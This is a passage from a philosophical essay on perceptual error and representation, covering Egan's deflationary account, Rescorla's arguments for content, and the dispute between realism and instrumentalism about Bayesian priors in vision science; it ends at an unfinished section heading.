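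Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, defends the category of illusion by defining it more narrowly. According to Rogers, Todorović holds that a classical illusion occurs when a change in context alters how we perceive an unchanged target, as when the fins alter the apparent length of the line, and he sets further criteria as well. Todorović accepts that people who see the Ames room as rectangular are wrong about it, but calls it at most a near-illusion because it meets only some of his criteria. Rogers replies that "context" is a label, not an explanation, and questions whether the visual system separates targets from contexts at all. If Todorović's definition is reasonable, however, "illusion" does not just mean "inaccurate percept", and the quick argument from that definition fails.

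In *Beyond Illusions*, Heiko Hecht separates illusion from perceptual error by proposing that an illusion is a discrepancy that someone notices. By this definition, a driver in fog to whom the car looks slower than it is has no illusion until they check the speedometer and notice the difference, even though the error was already there. Hecht also thinks that the most spectacular illusions occur where perception is nearly right.

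## Could content be only a way of describing the computation?

Morgan and colleagues treat "illusion" as a value judgement that experimenters add to an account of what the visual system measures. The philosopher Frances Egan takes a similar view of accuracy conditions in general. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that computational theories describe real states of the brain, but that theorists assign contents to those states for their own purposes. If she is right, vision science could succeed completely without giving us reason to believe that any perceptual state is accurate or inaccurate in itself.

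### Real vehicles and assigned contents

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* starts with a machine that adds and describes it using two mappings. The first groups the machine's physical states by what they do. For example, if the machine responds the same way to every voltage between 1.9 and 2.1, those voltages all count as one state, A. Voltages near 3 count as state B and voltages near 5 as state C, and A and B together cause C. The second mapping assigns 2 to A, 3 to B and 5 to C. The machine adds if every pair of states causes the state whose number is the sum of theirs.

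The grouped states are the vehicles. Egan is a realist about them and compares them to genes, which biologists also group by what they do, ignoring some of their chemistry. She calls the numbers mathematical content. Marr's filter has this kind of content too, since its inputs stand for an array of values and its outputs stand for how quickly the values change across it.

This description fits the filter wherever it is. Egan thinks each of the senses may well contain a mechanism that computes the same function, and that the visual filter would still compute it in a world where light behaved differently. But in that world the computation might not help anyone see. A theory of vision therefore also needs an "ecological component": facts about the normal environment, including which distal properties usually accompany which internal states. Egan calls the vehicles, function, algorithm and environmental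 facts together the theory proper.

Distal content is not on that list. A vision scientist might describe a state as representing an edge. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan calls this description a gloss, meaning an informal characterization. The gloss is useful because it connects the mathematics to the abilities psychologists set out to explain, such as knowing where an object is, which we ordinarily describe in terms of representation.

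### An edge detector on a hundred occasions

Suppose an edge detector goes into a certain state on 100 occasions. The boundary of an object causes the state 90 times, the edge of a shadow eight times, and random noise in the eye twice. The theory proper covers all 100 occasions in the same way, because the detector does its usual calculation every time. It also includes the fact that the state usually occurs with an object's boundary, but nothing so far makes the state a mistake on any of the 100 occasions.

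Now a theorist adds that the state represents the boundary of an object. Under this gloss, 90 runs are correct and 10 are mistakes. If the theorist had said instead that the state represents a sharp change in the light, 98 runs would have been correct, and only the two that noise caused would have been mistakes. On Egan's account, a state has an accuracy condition only relative to such a gloss, and theorists choose the gloss that suits what they want to explain. Someone who wants to know how people avoid walking into furniture will probably choose boundaries, while someone following the signal from one stage of processing to the next may prefer changes in the light.

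Her other example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves. The frog's internal state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state represents a fly, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks a theorist who studies the frog's place in its environment will choose "fly", while one who studies how its visual mechanism works might choose "small dark moving thing".

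Egan also has a story that bears on Burge's dispute with Segal over cracks and shadows. A textbook writer describes a visual mechanism as representing edges. An editor then asks for an edition that will also sell on another planet, where the same mechanism responds to shadows instead, so the writer invents the word "edgedow" to cover both. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers have to consult an appendix to learn how edgedows help them see the things around them. Egan argues that "edge" and "edgedow" are equally respectable scientifically, and that the choice between them is one of convenience. If so, the question of whether Burge's woman sees the crack wrongly has no answer until someone says what the description is for.

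Mathematical content also allows for error, but of a different kind. Egan accepts that a device can malfunction and misrepresent the output of its function, as a calculator does if it shows 6 for 2 + 3. But in a typical illusion, the mechanism computes its function correctly in unusual surroundings. So mathematical content can't account for the error of someone who mistakes a shadow for an object's boundary.

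Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, is not persuaded by the argument from such choices. We may be unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests determine what they represent. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that a state of the same kind could have had another content in another system. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and what it measures depends on where it is and what it is for.

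Orlandi seems right that vagueness about content doesn't make content a matter of choice. The comparison with a barometer is less helpful, because people decide whether the instrument's function is to measure air pressure or height. When a storm lowers the pressure, the instrument shows the pressure correctly, but if someone is using it as an altimeter, it shows too great a height. The comparison counts against Egan only if the visual system has its function whether or not anyone decides on it, and Burge and Dretske disagree about what could give it one.

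### Chomsky's stricter reading

Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan. In a 1995 passage that Egan quotes, he discusses experiments in which people see a cube, and denies that there is any meaningful question about the content of their internal representations: "No notion like 'content', or 'representation of', figures within the theory". A real rotating cube, brief flashes on a screen or some other stimulation of the retina could all produce the same internal state. Chomsky thinks scientists classify that state by its role in processing. "Cube representation" then names a type of state, much as "unicorn picture" names a type of picture even though there are no unicorns.

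In Ullman's film of moving dots, for example, viewers see two turning cylinders when they are looking at a flat screen. Ullman's theory explains how the changing dots lead to that state, through the assumption that a rigid object is moving. On Chomsky's reading, this explanation is complete, and the theory contains no notion of misperception. If we add that the viewers have misperceived the screen, we are expressing an everyday interest in whether people get things right.

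Egan agrees with Chomsky that misperception and error do not belong to the theory proper. She rejects his claim that the theory's states represent nothing, because to describe a mechanism as computing a function is already to treat its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values. She also thinks Chomsky undervalues the gloss. Psychologists want to explain capacities, which people can exercise well or badly. Without the gloss, they would have an account of changes in the brain but could not show that it was an account of seeing. Chomsky dismisses the interests behind the gloss as parochial. Egan replies that biology serves such interests too, because the line between living and non-living matter is as arbitrary from the standpoint of fundamental physics as the line between a rational process and a mistake.

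One objection to this defence of the gloss is that representation was part of the science from the start. A reader of Egan's blog summary argued that researchers who begin with an ability to see or to catch prey have already interpreted what the animal is doing. Egan accepts that theorists describe what they want to explain in such terms, but denies that their explanation must use them too. Her reply is fair as far as logic goes, as the example of sunrises showed.

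Egan writes that eliminativists such as Chomsky are right in a sense, because a naturalistic explanation of our capacities must eventually do without content. Chirimuuta replies, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, that if scientific explanation admits only causal relations to begin with, the absence of content from it is not a discovery and doesn't count against our ordinary notion of representation. Similarly, someone who rejects the third premise of Burge and Rescorla's argument, that the science would explain less without accuracy conditions, removes a reason to believe that perceptual states have accuracy conditions but doesn't show that they lack them.

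### Metres, feet and the slow-speed prior

Rescorla thinks Egan has the priorities backwards, and that the mathematics depends on our conventions in a way that the content does not. His example is the prior for slow speeds that explains why people travel too far in the dead-reckoning experiment. Suppose this prior gives a probability of 0.6 to speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second. The same speeds lie between 0 and 3.28 feet per second. In metres, the curve for the prior has an average height of 0.6 over this range. In feet, it is 3.28 times as wide and has an average height of only 0.18, so the area under it is still 0.6. In general, if p is the curve in metres and q the curve in feet:

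q(y) = p(y / 3.28) / 3.28

These are two different mathematical functions, but they describe the same prior. Nobody supposes that the human navigation system works in metres or feet, so Rescorla concludes that neither curve is psychologically real. He makes the same point about single estimates. If we learn only that a traveller's navigation system has estimated a speed of 5, we can't explain why the traveller went too far, because we don't know whether this means 5 metres per second or 5 feet per second. The represented speed, rather than the number, therefore explains the error.

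Egan finds this argument "very puzzling". She compares it to thinking that anyone who says a device adds must also believe that it represents its sums in base 10. The comparison isn't exact, because a change of units can give us a different function, while a change of base affects only how we write the function down. The numerals 10 in base ten and 1010 in base two stand for the same number, but a speed of 10 in metres per second is about 32.8 in feet per second, which is a different number.

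Still, the comparison contains a good point, which is that some mathematical descriptions stay the same when the units change. Addition is one example, since lengths of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres, and the same lengths in feet, 6.56 and 9.84, make 16.40. The rule for combining a prior with a likelihood is another. Rescorla himself says that Bayes' theorem does not depend on our conventions and that the mind often computes something close to the posterior.

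The model of low-contrast patterns gives a more specific case. With a prior of width 4 and noise of 2, both in degrees per second, the estimate was the measured speed times 16/20. A degree has 60 minutes of arc, so in minutes the two figures are 240 and 120, and the multiplier is 240² / (240² + 120²), which is still 0.8. The weight of 0.82 that Ernst and Banks predicted for sight would also be the same in inches as in millimetres. The same holds for the position of Marr's zero-crossings. If we measure light in a unit a third as large, the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 becomes 30, 30, 30, 150, 150, 150. The second differences are now 0, 120, −120, 0, and their sign changes in the same place as before.

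The units argument therefore works against a description that treats particular numbers as psychologically real, but not against one that gives only ratios and other relations that hold in every system of units. Egan can say that the theory proper describes only such relations, and she seems to have moved in that direction. Egan (2018) wrote in conference slides that the states of a computing system "literally represent" the arguments and values of its function. In her 2025 book, according to Orlandi, she compares the numbers to those on a measuring scale. An object with a mass of seven grams has no meaningful relation to the number seven; we use the number to place its mass among other masses.

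Orlandi wonders whether "mathematical content" should still be called content if it is only this. The change makes Egan's position easier to defend against Rescorla, but it also brings her closer to Chomsky, against whom she had argued that the states in the theory represent mathematical objects.

### What makes it a prior about speed?

Rescorla also argues that the curve alone doesn't show that the prior concerns speed, and this argument does not depend on units. He adds, against Egan, that the sizes or speeds the states represent are "all we have to go on" when we say which states a model is about.

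Mathematics alone clearly can't distinguish an estimate of speed from an estimate of size. But the theory proper also contains the ecological component, and Egan can use it to identify a state as the one that normally rises and falls with the traveller's speed. This seems enough to tell the two estimates apart. The ecological component is less help with the prior, which stays the same whether the traveller moves slowly or quickly. Egan would have to identify the prior indirectly, as whatever lowers the speed-related state when the evidence is poor.

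The claim that the traveller underestimates the speed is a harder case for Egan. Suppose that whenever people move at 2 metres per second over sparse ground, they enter the state that Rescorla would describe as an estimate of 1.25. In those conditions the state correlates with a speed of 2, so correlation gives us no reason to call it an estimate of 1.25, or to call it too low. Rescorla says it is too low because of what it represents. Egan can reply that a causal explanation is enough: sparse ground weakens the state, the weaker state makes the running total grow more slowly, and so the person stops later. This explains where the person stops, but leaves out that the person was wrong about anything. Whether that is an omission depends on whether the error was one of the things to be explained. Rescorla thinks it was, because people overshoot only if they have a target.

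The two sides also disagree about how much a Bayesian model tells us about what happens inside the head. Rescorla takes Egan to hold that computational models describe only inputs and outputs, and objects that Bayesian models place a prior, a likelihood and a posterior between the two. This objection does not apply to her general account, which explicitly counts algorithms, structures and processes as parts of a computational theory. Her narrower claim is that Bayesian models do not yet specify the structures that carry the probabilities or the causal processes that involve them. She summarises the consequence as "no vehicles, no representations", and treats the contents that modellers mention as placeholders until someone finds the mechanism.

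Rescorla replies that Egan does not examine a single Bayesian model to support this answer, and that it fits only the view that these models are tools for prediction. The second objection may be too strong, since a scientist can believe that the brain has something like a prior without knowing how neurons carry it. But when Egan asks how theorists could describe internal states they have yet to specify, except by their presumed distal contents, she in effect grants that psychologists cannot yet state their best Bayesian explanations without distal content. For these models, then, her claim that content is only a gloss is a prediction about what a later theory will look like.

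### Face cells that compute the same function

Neuroscience offers a better test because researchers have recorded from the cells that carry out the computation. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*), Heemskerk (2025) accepts two conditions that Egan sets for content to be part of a theory. Scientists must use content to tell the states apart, and something other than their convenience must determine what the content is. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets both.

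Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and worked out the main ways the faces differed. They could then describe any face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the hairline, face width and eye height) and 25 for its appearance (such as skin texture and hue). They recorded from cells in two regions of the monkeys' brains and found that cells responded to an average of about six of these dimensions. Most cells in one region responded to shape, and most in the other to appearance.

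All the cells appeared to compute a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers term by term and adds the results. For example, a face might be described by two numbers for shape and two for appearance, (2, 1, 3, 1). A shape cell with the weights (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 2 + 2, or 4. An appearance cell with the weights (0, 0, 1, 2) gives 3 + 2, or 5. Heemskerk argues that the function these cells compute can't distinguish them, since both take a dot product. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they are about, shape or appearance.

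Someone might object that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle fixes the weights. The researchers found them by measuring which features of a face each cell responds to. Without that information, the weights would be an arbitrary list of numbers from which we could learn little about how monkeys recognise faces.

That is true, but Egan never said that mathematics was enough. A cell's tendency to respond to the shape of a face seems to belong in her ecological component. Heemskerk thinks this component is too loose, because a cell whose activity correlates with faces will also correlate with whatever accompanies faces, such as hands. Heemskerk narrows the content down by looking at what the brain itself can decode. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, while every later neuron treats any rate above 50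 as if it were 50. An experimenter could use a recording of the neuron to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not tell them apart from its firing, so the difference between green and blue can't be part of the content.

Heemskerk draws three principles from this case for finding studies in which content helps to explain a capacity. Researchers should have a hypothesis about what the brain can decode, they should describe the content in technical terms that they can test, and the capacity they are explaining should deal with the outside world, as recognising faces does. By the second principle, "shape" in Chang and Tsao's study is a genuine content because they define it precisely, while "face" is only a gloss. The study has so far met the first principle only in part. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but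 further tests are needed to show whether the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way.

Heemskerk's limits on decoding weaken the claim that only a theorist's purposes can determine what a state is about. But they are causal facts, which Egan could add to the theory proper without calling them content. They also don't determine what would make a cell's response wrong. If a mask with the right hairline and width drives a shape cell, the cell has responded to a shape that is really there. The study better supports the view that such cells carry quite specific information, which Burge would call registration, than the view that they have accuracy conditions.

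### Can we find the vehicles without the contents?

Other critics doubt Egan's realism about vehicles, which was supposed to be the secure part of her view. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't identify a vehicle without assigning it a content. The brain is full of signals, and nothing about a signal marks it as a vehicle. Researchers therefore look for activity that correlates with some feature of the stimulus or the behaviour, suppose that the activity represents this feature, and then revise their ideas about the vehicle and its content together.

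The revision can change what counts as the vehicle. Suppose a cell fires 10 times in a second, sometimes at even intervals and sometimes in bursts. These patterns are the same vehicle if only the rate matters, but different vehicles if the timing matters too. Researchers will decide by checking whether the bursts accompany a difference in what the animal sees or does. Mace and Roskies think that because scientists depend so heavily on content, leaving it out of the theory is only "a verbal maneuver". They suspect that Egan will have to either accept that vehicles depend on our purposes as much as contents do, or accept that both are real.

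In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that a feature of the stimulus is not itself a content. The relation between the feature and the neural activity is usually causal, and she puts it in the theory proper. She accepts that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to the vehicle. Similarly, doctors may discover a virus by looking for the cause of a rash, but it would be the same virus if it caused no rash.

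Egan makes the stronger case here, especially since Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal language. Mace and Roskies would have a stronger argument if they showed that two groups of researchers with different interests would divide the same activity into different vehicles, and that nothing in the brain gave a reason to prefer either division.

Shagrir gives a case of roughly this kind for mathematical content in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Take an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high if at least one input is high, and low otherwise. If high voltage means "true", the output is true when either input is true, and the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, and the same gate computes AND. Suppose two robot arms contain this gate. In one, a high voltage signals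 pressure on one side of the grip, so a high output signals pressure on either side, and we explain the arm's movement by OR. In the other, low voltages signal pressure, and we explain the movement by AND. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If distal content is only a gloss, the choice of function would then be partly a gloss too.

Egan could answer that the wiring settles the matter, because pressure raises the voltage in one arm and lowers it in the other. Shagrir notes that others have given causal answers like this, but that the same ambiguity can return for the whole system, so some of them turn to facts about the environment. Egan's ecological component already includes such facts, and she could use them here without mentioning content. But the function would then depend on the environment, and she could no longer say without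 qualification that Marr's filter would compute the same function in an eye, an ear or a brain in a vat.

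## Are the priors in Bayesian models real states of the perceiver?

Rescorla's version of the argument needs realism about Bayesian models, the view that priors and posteriors are actual states of the perceiver. Instrumentalists hold that the models are useful for predicting behaviour but are not evidence about the states that produce it. A tide table compiled from old harbour records, for example, can predict high water accurately without describing what moves the sea. If the slow-speed model is only a tool of this kind, its success gives us no reason to believe that anyone has a state that gives slow speeds a high probability. This doubt goes further than Egan's. Egan thinks the contents mentioned in Bayesian models are placeholders until someone finds the mechanism, but if instrumentalism is right, the perceiver may have no states for those contents to belong to.

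### The case for instrumentalism

In *Bayes in the Brain*, Colombo and Seriès defend instrumentalism by looking at how scientists use the models. Their main example is Ernst and Banks's experiment, in which people combined sight and touch almost exactly as an ideal observer would. Colombo and Seriès point out that Ernst and Banks derived their prediction from general ideas about information rather than from data about the mechanisms of either sense. Someone could match the predictions without representing any probabilities, for example by using a look-up table that gives sight a weight of 0.82 for the clearest display and 0.15 for the noisiest. Colombo and Seriès still think realism will be justified if Bayesian models also come to predict features of the neural mechanisms.

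Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, object that a model can leave out the mechanism and still explain something. For example, biologists explain why some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years by showing that such cycles overlap least with those of other creatures. A realist can believe this explanation. The point is sound, but it doesn't help Rescorla. He needs states inside the perceiver that concern speeds or sizes, and a true account of how inputs relate to outputs doesn't provide them.

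Another reason for doubt is that Bayesian models have rivals. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, list several other mathematical ways to handle uncertainty. In one of them, a state might give white paper a probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, rather than exactly 0.82. They argue that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, no more unifying and no more rational than its rivals, and that scientists may favour it partly because statistics and machine learning supply so many tools for it. They conclude that we should remain agnostic about whether Bayesian models are true. Rescorla would reply that a rival framework offers a rival explanation only once someone uses it to explain something, and that nobody has used one to account for motion illusions as well as the Bayesian model does. Even if someone did, a state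 that gave white paper a range of probabilities would still be about white paper.

Ned Block argues that natural selection favours behaviour that suits uncertain conditions, whatever mechanism produces it. His example, which Rescorla discusses, is an experiment on pea plants by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh. They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. This is a sensible way to take risks. For example, if a root needs 5 units, a steady 3 is never enough, but a supply that varies between 0 and 6 sometimes is. Plants have no nervous system, and Block thinks it safe to say that they don't represent averages or risks. Our visual systems might likewise behave in a Bayesian way without representing probabilities.

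Rescorla agrees about the plants but denies that human vision is a similar case. The experiment shows that root growth is sensitive to the average and the variability of the nutrients, but nobody has proposed a prior or a likelihood for the plant, let alone used them to predict many different results. This reply shows that we have better evidence for priors in people than in pea plants. Human vision might still imitate Bayesian inference by other means, and Rescorla has a further argument against that possibility.

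### Estimates that follow recent experience

Rescorla's argument from altered priors rests on the observation that people's perceptual estimates change when conditions change, often as one would expect if a prior had adapted. The retraining of the light-from-above assumption is one example. *Iterative Bayesian Estimation as an Explanation for Range and Regression Effects* (Petzschner and Glasauer, 2011) provides another.

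Fourteen people used a joystick to move through a virtual desert on a screen. On each trial, the computer stopped them after a certain distance. They then tried to travel the same distance, and pressed a button when they thought they had done so. The speed changed between the two journeys, so they could not rely on counting seconds. The distances ranged from 1 to 10 metres in one session, 5 to 14 in another and 10 to 19 in a third. During the first 20 trials of a session, an object appeared at the correct distance after each attempt. The other 180 trials gave no feedback.

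In every session, people overestimated the shorter distances and underestimated the longer ones, so their answers were biased towards the session's average. They therefore reproduced the same distance differently in different sessions. This effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 people for distances, and in all 14 for turns.

Petzschner and Glasauer's model combines the measured distance with a prior on a logarithmic scale. One version, in which the prior stays at the session's average, fitted the group's results best when the prior had a weight of 0.4. Leaving out a small correction, this gives:

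estimate = prior^0.4 × measurement^0.6

For a measured distance of 10 metres, the estimate is about 7.9 metres in the session with the shortest distances (average 5.5 metres) and about 11.6 metres in the session with the longest (average 14.5 metres). Another version of the model, which is not given the average at the start and updates the prior after every trial, fitted about equally well.

Realists can explain these results by saying that the prior changed to match the distances people had encountered. Instrumentalists can put a new prior into the model for each session, but Rescorla argues that they have no principled reason to expect this particular change.

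### Could something else imitate a changing prior?

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, replies that whatever imitates the effect of a prior might also imitate the effect of a change in the prior. Rescorla accepts that this is possible, but says Block would have to describe a specific mechanism and show that it explains the results at least as well. An obvious candidate is learning from rewards, which can train a system to imitate Bayesian inference, but Petzschner and Glasauer's participants got no feedback after the first 20 trials, so they had no reward to learn from.

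Thurley (2016), in *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*, provides a mechanism of the sort Rescorla asks for, although Thurley's aim was to show how neurons could carry out a near-optimal strategy and not to refute realism. In this model, a noisy signal builds up while a person experiences a stimulus, and its final level is the measurement. To reproduce the stimulus, a second signal builds up until it reaches a threshold. The threshold combines the new measurement with the threshold from the previous trial:

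new threshold = a × measurement + (1 − a) × old threshold

Thurley worked this out for time intervals, but it applies to distances too. If a is 0.6 and the two signals grow at the same rate, the average answer for a 10-metre journey will be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5.5, or 8.2 metres, in the short-distance session and 11.8 metres in the long-distance one. The model needs no feedback and stores one number rather than a probability distribution.

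Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, tested explanations of this kind more closely by reanalysing the 2011 data. They found that when one journey was a metre longer, people's answer on the next trial was about 10 centimetres longer on average. A fixed prior predicts no effect, while a simple running average predicts one that is too large. With a at 0.6, the previous measurement has a weight of 0.4 × 0.6 in the current threshold, which would add 24 centimetres. Glasauer and Shi note that a prior updated in the simplest way eventually behaves like a running reference value, so this result counts against the simplest Bayesian updating as much as against Thurley's threshold.

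Glasauer and Shi's own model falls between these extremes. It assumes that each stimulus comes from a distribution whose average may change from trial to trial. In an experiment on durations, this was the best model for 8 of 14 people, and a fixed prior was enough for the other 6. That favours Rescorla slightly, because Glasauer and Shi reached the better model by asking what a Bayesian observer might assume about the source of the stimuli. But once the weights in such a model settle, it only has to update two stored numbers, and an instrumentalist could accept those without accepting any probabilities.

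Changes in people's answers may also arise after perception. In *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* (2025), people judged the direction in which they seemed to be moving. They underestimated its angle when the possible responses covered 80 degrees and overestimated it when they covered 160 or 240. In the study's model, this happens because people change how they convert what they perceive into a response. The joystick task had no such response scale, but the result is a reason not to assume that every change in people's answers reflects a change in a perceptual prior.

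Thurley's working model strengthens Block's reply, but it casts doubt only on the probabilities. The threshold still corresponds to a distance, and the argument from altered priors, even if it succeeds, doesn't settle whether the threshold represents that distance or only registers it.

### Priors as biases

A person can also accept that priors are real but deny that they represent anything, as Orlandi does in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*. Orlandi allows that a successful Bayesian model describes something real in the visual system, but thinks that a prior is a bias, a feature that makes some transitions between states more likely than others. It might be a connection through which activity in one group of neurons makes activity in another more likely. On this view, the light-from-above prior is a tendency to see a bump in response to certain patterns of shading. The resulting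 percept represents a bump and can be wrong, but the tendency that produces it has no accuracy condition.

Orlandi's main reason is that priors don't work like premises. They make a hypothesis more or less probable, much as a valve lets more or less water through. Orlandi adds that people can usually use their assumptions for many purposes, whereas only perception seems to use priors. For example, few people know that their visual system treats light as coming from above and slightly to the left. This second reason is weaker, because *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience* reports that people's estimates of distance shifted when they saw the word "short" or "long" beforehand. Perceptual estimates can evidently draw on information that comes in words.

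Orlandi also compares the persistence of illusions with the way a prejudice survives good arguments against it. Training can change priors, but this doesn't refute Orlandi, because repeated experience can change biases too.

Rescorla is a realist about priors, but he says that the brain may encode a prior implicitly and need not store it as a list of probabilities or as a sentence. Connections between neurons could presumably encode it, as the connections in Marr and Poggio's stereo network encoded the assumption that surfaces are smooth. Orlandi and Rescorla could therefore agree on what is in the brain and still disagree about whether it has content. If Orlandi is right that priors lack content, Rescorla can no longer use them as examples of representation, though he can still use the estimates they lead to.

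### How neurons might carry a distribution

Since no brain could store a separate probability for every range of speeds, neuroscientists have looked for more economical codes.

In a parametric code, neural activity determines a few numbers that define a distribution, such as its mean and variance. Each neuron responds most strongly to a preferred value, and the mean is the average of these values, weighted by how many times each neuron fires. Suppose three neurons prefer tilts of 0, 10 and 20 degrees and fire 10, 20 and 10 times. The mean is then 10 degrees. In one version of the code, the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of firings. If a fainter pattern makes the neurons fire only 5, 10 and 5 times, the mean stays at 10 degrees but the variance doubles.

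In a sampling code, activity at any moment represents one possible value, and more probable values are represented more often. A neuron's voltage might represent 9, 10 and 11 degrees at successive moments when the evidence is good, and 2, 10 and 18 when it is poor. The mean is the same in both cases, but the wider fluctuations represent greater uncertainty. Rescorla reports that both proposals are biologically plausible but neither is yet well confirmed.

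Gross, in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, describes two experiments that looked for uncertainty in the visual cortex. In one, van Bergen and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they judged the tilt of striped patterns. The researchers assumed a parametric code and used it to estimate, on each trial, how uncertain the tilt was given the brain activity. When this uncertainty was high, people's answers varied more and were more biased away from vertical and horizontal. The link with variability held even among trials with the same tilt, so a difference between the patterns could not explain it.

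Walker and colleagues recorded from neurons in macaques while the monkeys sorted striped patterns into two groups that had the same average tilt but different spreads. They trained a deep neural network on 80 per cent of the recordings and used it to work out likelihoods from the rest. They predicted the monkeys' choices better from the full shape of the likelihood than from a single best estimate of the tilt.

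Both results provide some of the evidence about the mechanism that Colombo and Seriès demand, but they concern the likelihood, not the prior. Block also offers another reading of the 2015 experiment, in which several representations without probabilities compete, and uncertainty is just the degree of competition. Gross replies that if the competition follows the same calculations as the parametric code, Block has only renamed the probabilities, and if it doesn't, Block needs to specify how it works so that researchers can compare it with the parametric code.

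Block's other objection is that brain activity can be sensitive to uncertainty without representing it, as with the pea plants. Gross suggests that a state might involve probability without being about probability. Someone can be 70 per cent confident that it is cold outside without having any belief about probabilities. Similarly, a visual state might give a certain weight to the hypothesis that a line is vertical, which is a hypothesis only about the line. Part of the dispute is over words, and Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021) try to clarify the definitions in *Is perception probabilistic?*. Gross's suggestion is enough for Rescorla's argument, because the state would still have content about the environment. It would not satisfy someone who doubts that the state is about the line at all.

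### Is near-optimal behaviour evidence of a prior?

Artificial networks can easily learn Bayesian behaviour without being given a prior or any probabilities. Suppose we train a network on examples from the room with white and grey paper, and score its answers by squared error. For an input of 80 units with a soft edge, the answer with the lowest average error is 0.73, which is also the Bayesian estimate, so training pushes the network towards it.

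Orhan and Ma (2017) showed this more widely in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*. They trained simple, general-purpose networks on nine common laboratory tasks, and the networks performed nearly optimally. Earlier researchers had usually designed the probabilistic operations by hand. Orhan and Ma also found that the trained networks' internal activity carried information about uncertainty, so the networks had not merely learned a list of answers.

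In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with memory on families of related tasks. The networks could then adapt to a new task from what they observed, without changing their connections. This gives Block a possible answer to Rescorla's point about feedback, because a brain that had already learned how to adjust to recent distances would need no reward during the experiment. But Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and found that each system could approximately simulate the other. Because the similarity extends beyond outputs to internal states, it is harder to say that such a network only behaves as if it were Bayesian.

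Near-optimal behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a separate internal prior. A better test is whether a change learned in one situation carries over to others. Maloney and Mamassian, whom Orlandi quotes, say that a Bayesian observer represents the prior, the likelihood and the gains or losses from each response separately. Suppose the prior for white paper in the shade falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and an observer learns this only from inputs with a soft edge. The posterior for white given a soft edge should fall from 0.82 to 0.53. If the observer stores the prior separately, the posterior for white when the soft edge is missing should also fall, from 0.11 to 0.03, without further practice. An observer using a look-up table would need new experience with each input.

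The experiments on the light-from-above prior gave mixed results on this kind of test, since retraining carried over to lightness judgements but not to visual search.

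## Do vision scientists agree that vision aims at accuracy?

Burge and Rescorla both appeal to the commitments of vision science, which assumes that vision scientists have much the same commitments. Many vision scientists do say that vision is accurate and that its purpose is to be accurate. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), in *The interface theory of perception*, reject this consensus but document it well. Stephen Palmer writes in his standard textbook that vision is "useful precisely because it is so accurate". Zygmunt Pizlo and colleagues think a theory of perception without veridicality would be like physics without the conservation laws. Marr thought visual systems had gradually evolved towards representing more objective aspects of the world.

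Other researchers disagree. Rainer Mausfeld, for instance, denied in 2015 that truth plays any role in explaining perception. If enough vision scientists agree with him, Burge and Rescorla can't support their case simply by citing vision science.

### Guiding a camera and sensing heat

The active vision approach starts from the actions vision has to guide. Springle takes the example of a surveillance system from a textbook by Frisby and Stone. The system turns a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. It could work from the image alone. If the moving patch is 40 pixels right of centre, the motor turns the camera right until the patch is central. This explanation doesn't mention the suspect's size, shape or distance, so Burge would presumably call the system's states registration.

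Other actions demand more. To pick up a mug, a robot has to open its gripper to the mug's width and extend its arm the right distance, and a single image determines neither. A visual system might therefore guide action by representing the world accurately, as Palmer and Marr both thought. Springle accepts that this is possible but points out that we can't assume it. Burge agrees, partly because of Akins's work on the sense of temperature.

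Akins criticized the traditional view that the senses should inform the brain about what is happening in the world, and where and when. On this view, the same temperature should produce the same response. But if someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. These sensations can't both be right about the water, but they are a good guide to what is happening to the hands, since the first is warming up and the second is cooling down.

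Akins thinks that most sensory systems supply what an animal needs to act, which may be much less than it would need to conceive of a world of objects and places. Her case study is temperature sensing, however, so it is only indirect evidence about vision, where Burge relies on the constancies.

Some psychologists doubt that the constancies belong wholly to vision. According to Springle, Granrud found that both children and adults see distant objects as smaller than they are. At some point between the ages of 5 and 10, children come to understand that distance makes things look smaller. Those who did not yet understand this gave the same answers whether the experimenter asked how big a thing looked or how big it really was. Granrud concludes that size constancy at long distances comes from judgement. This weakens one of Burge's examples, but it applies only beyond about 3 metres and doesn't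 bear on lightness constancy.

### Simulated evolution

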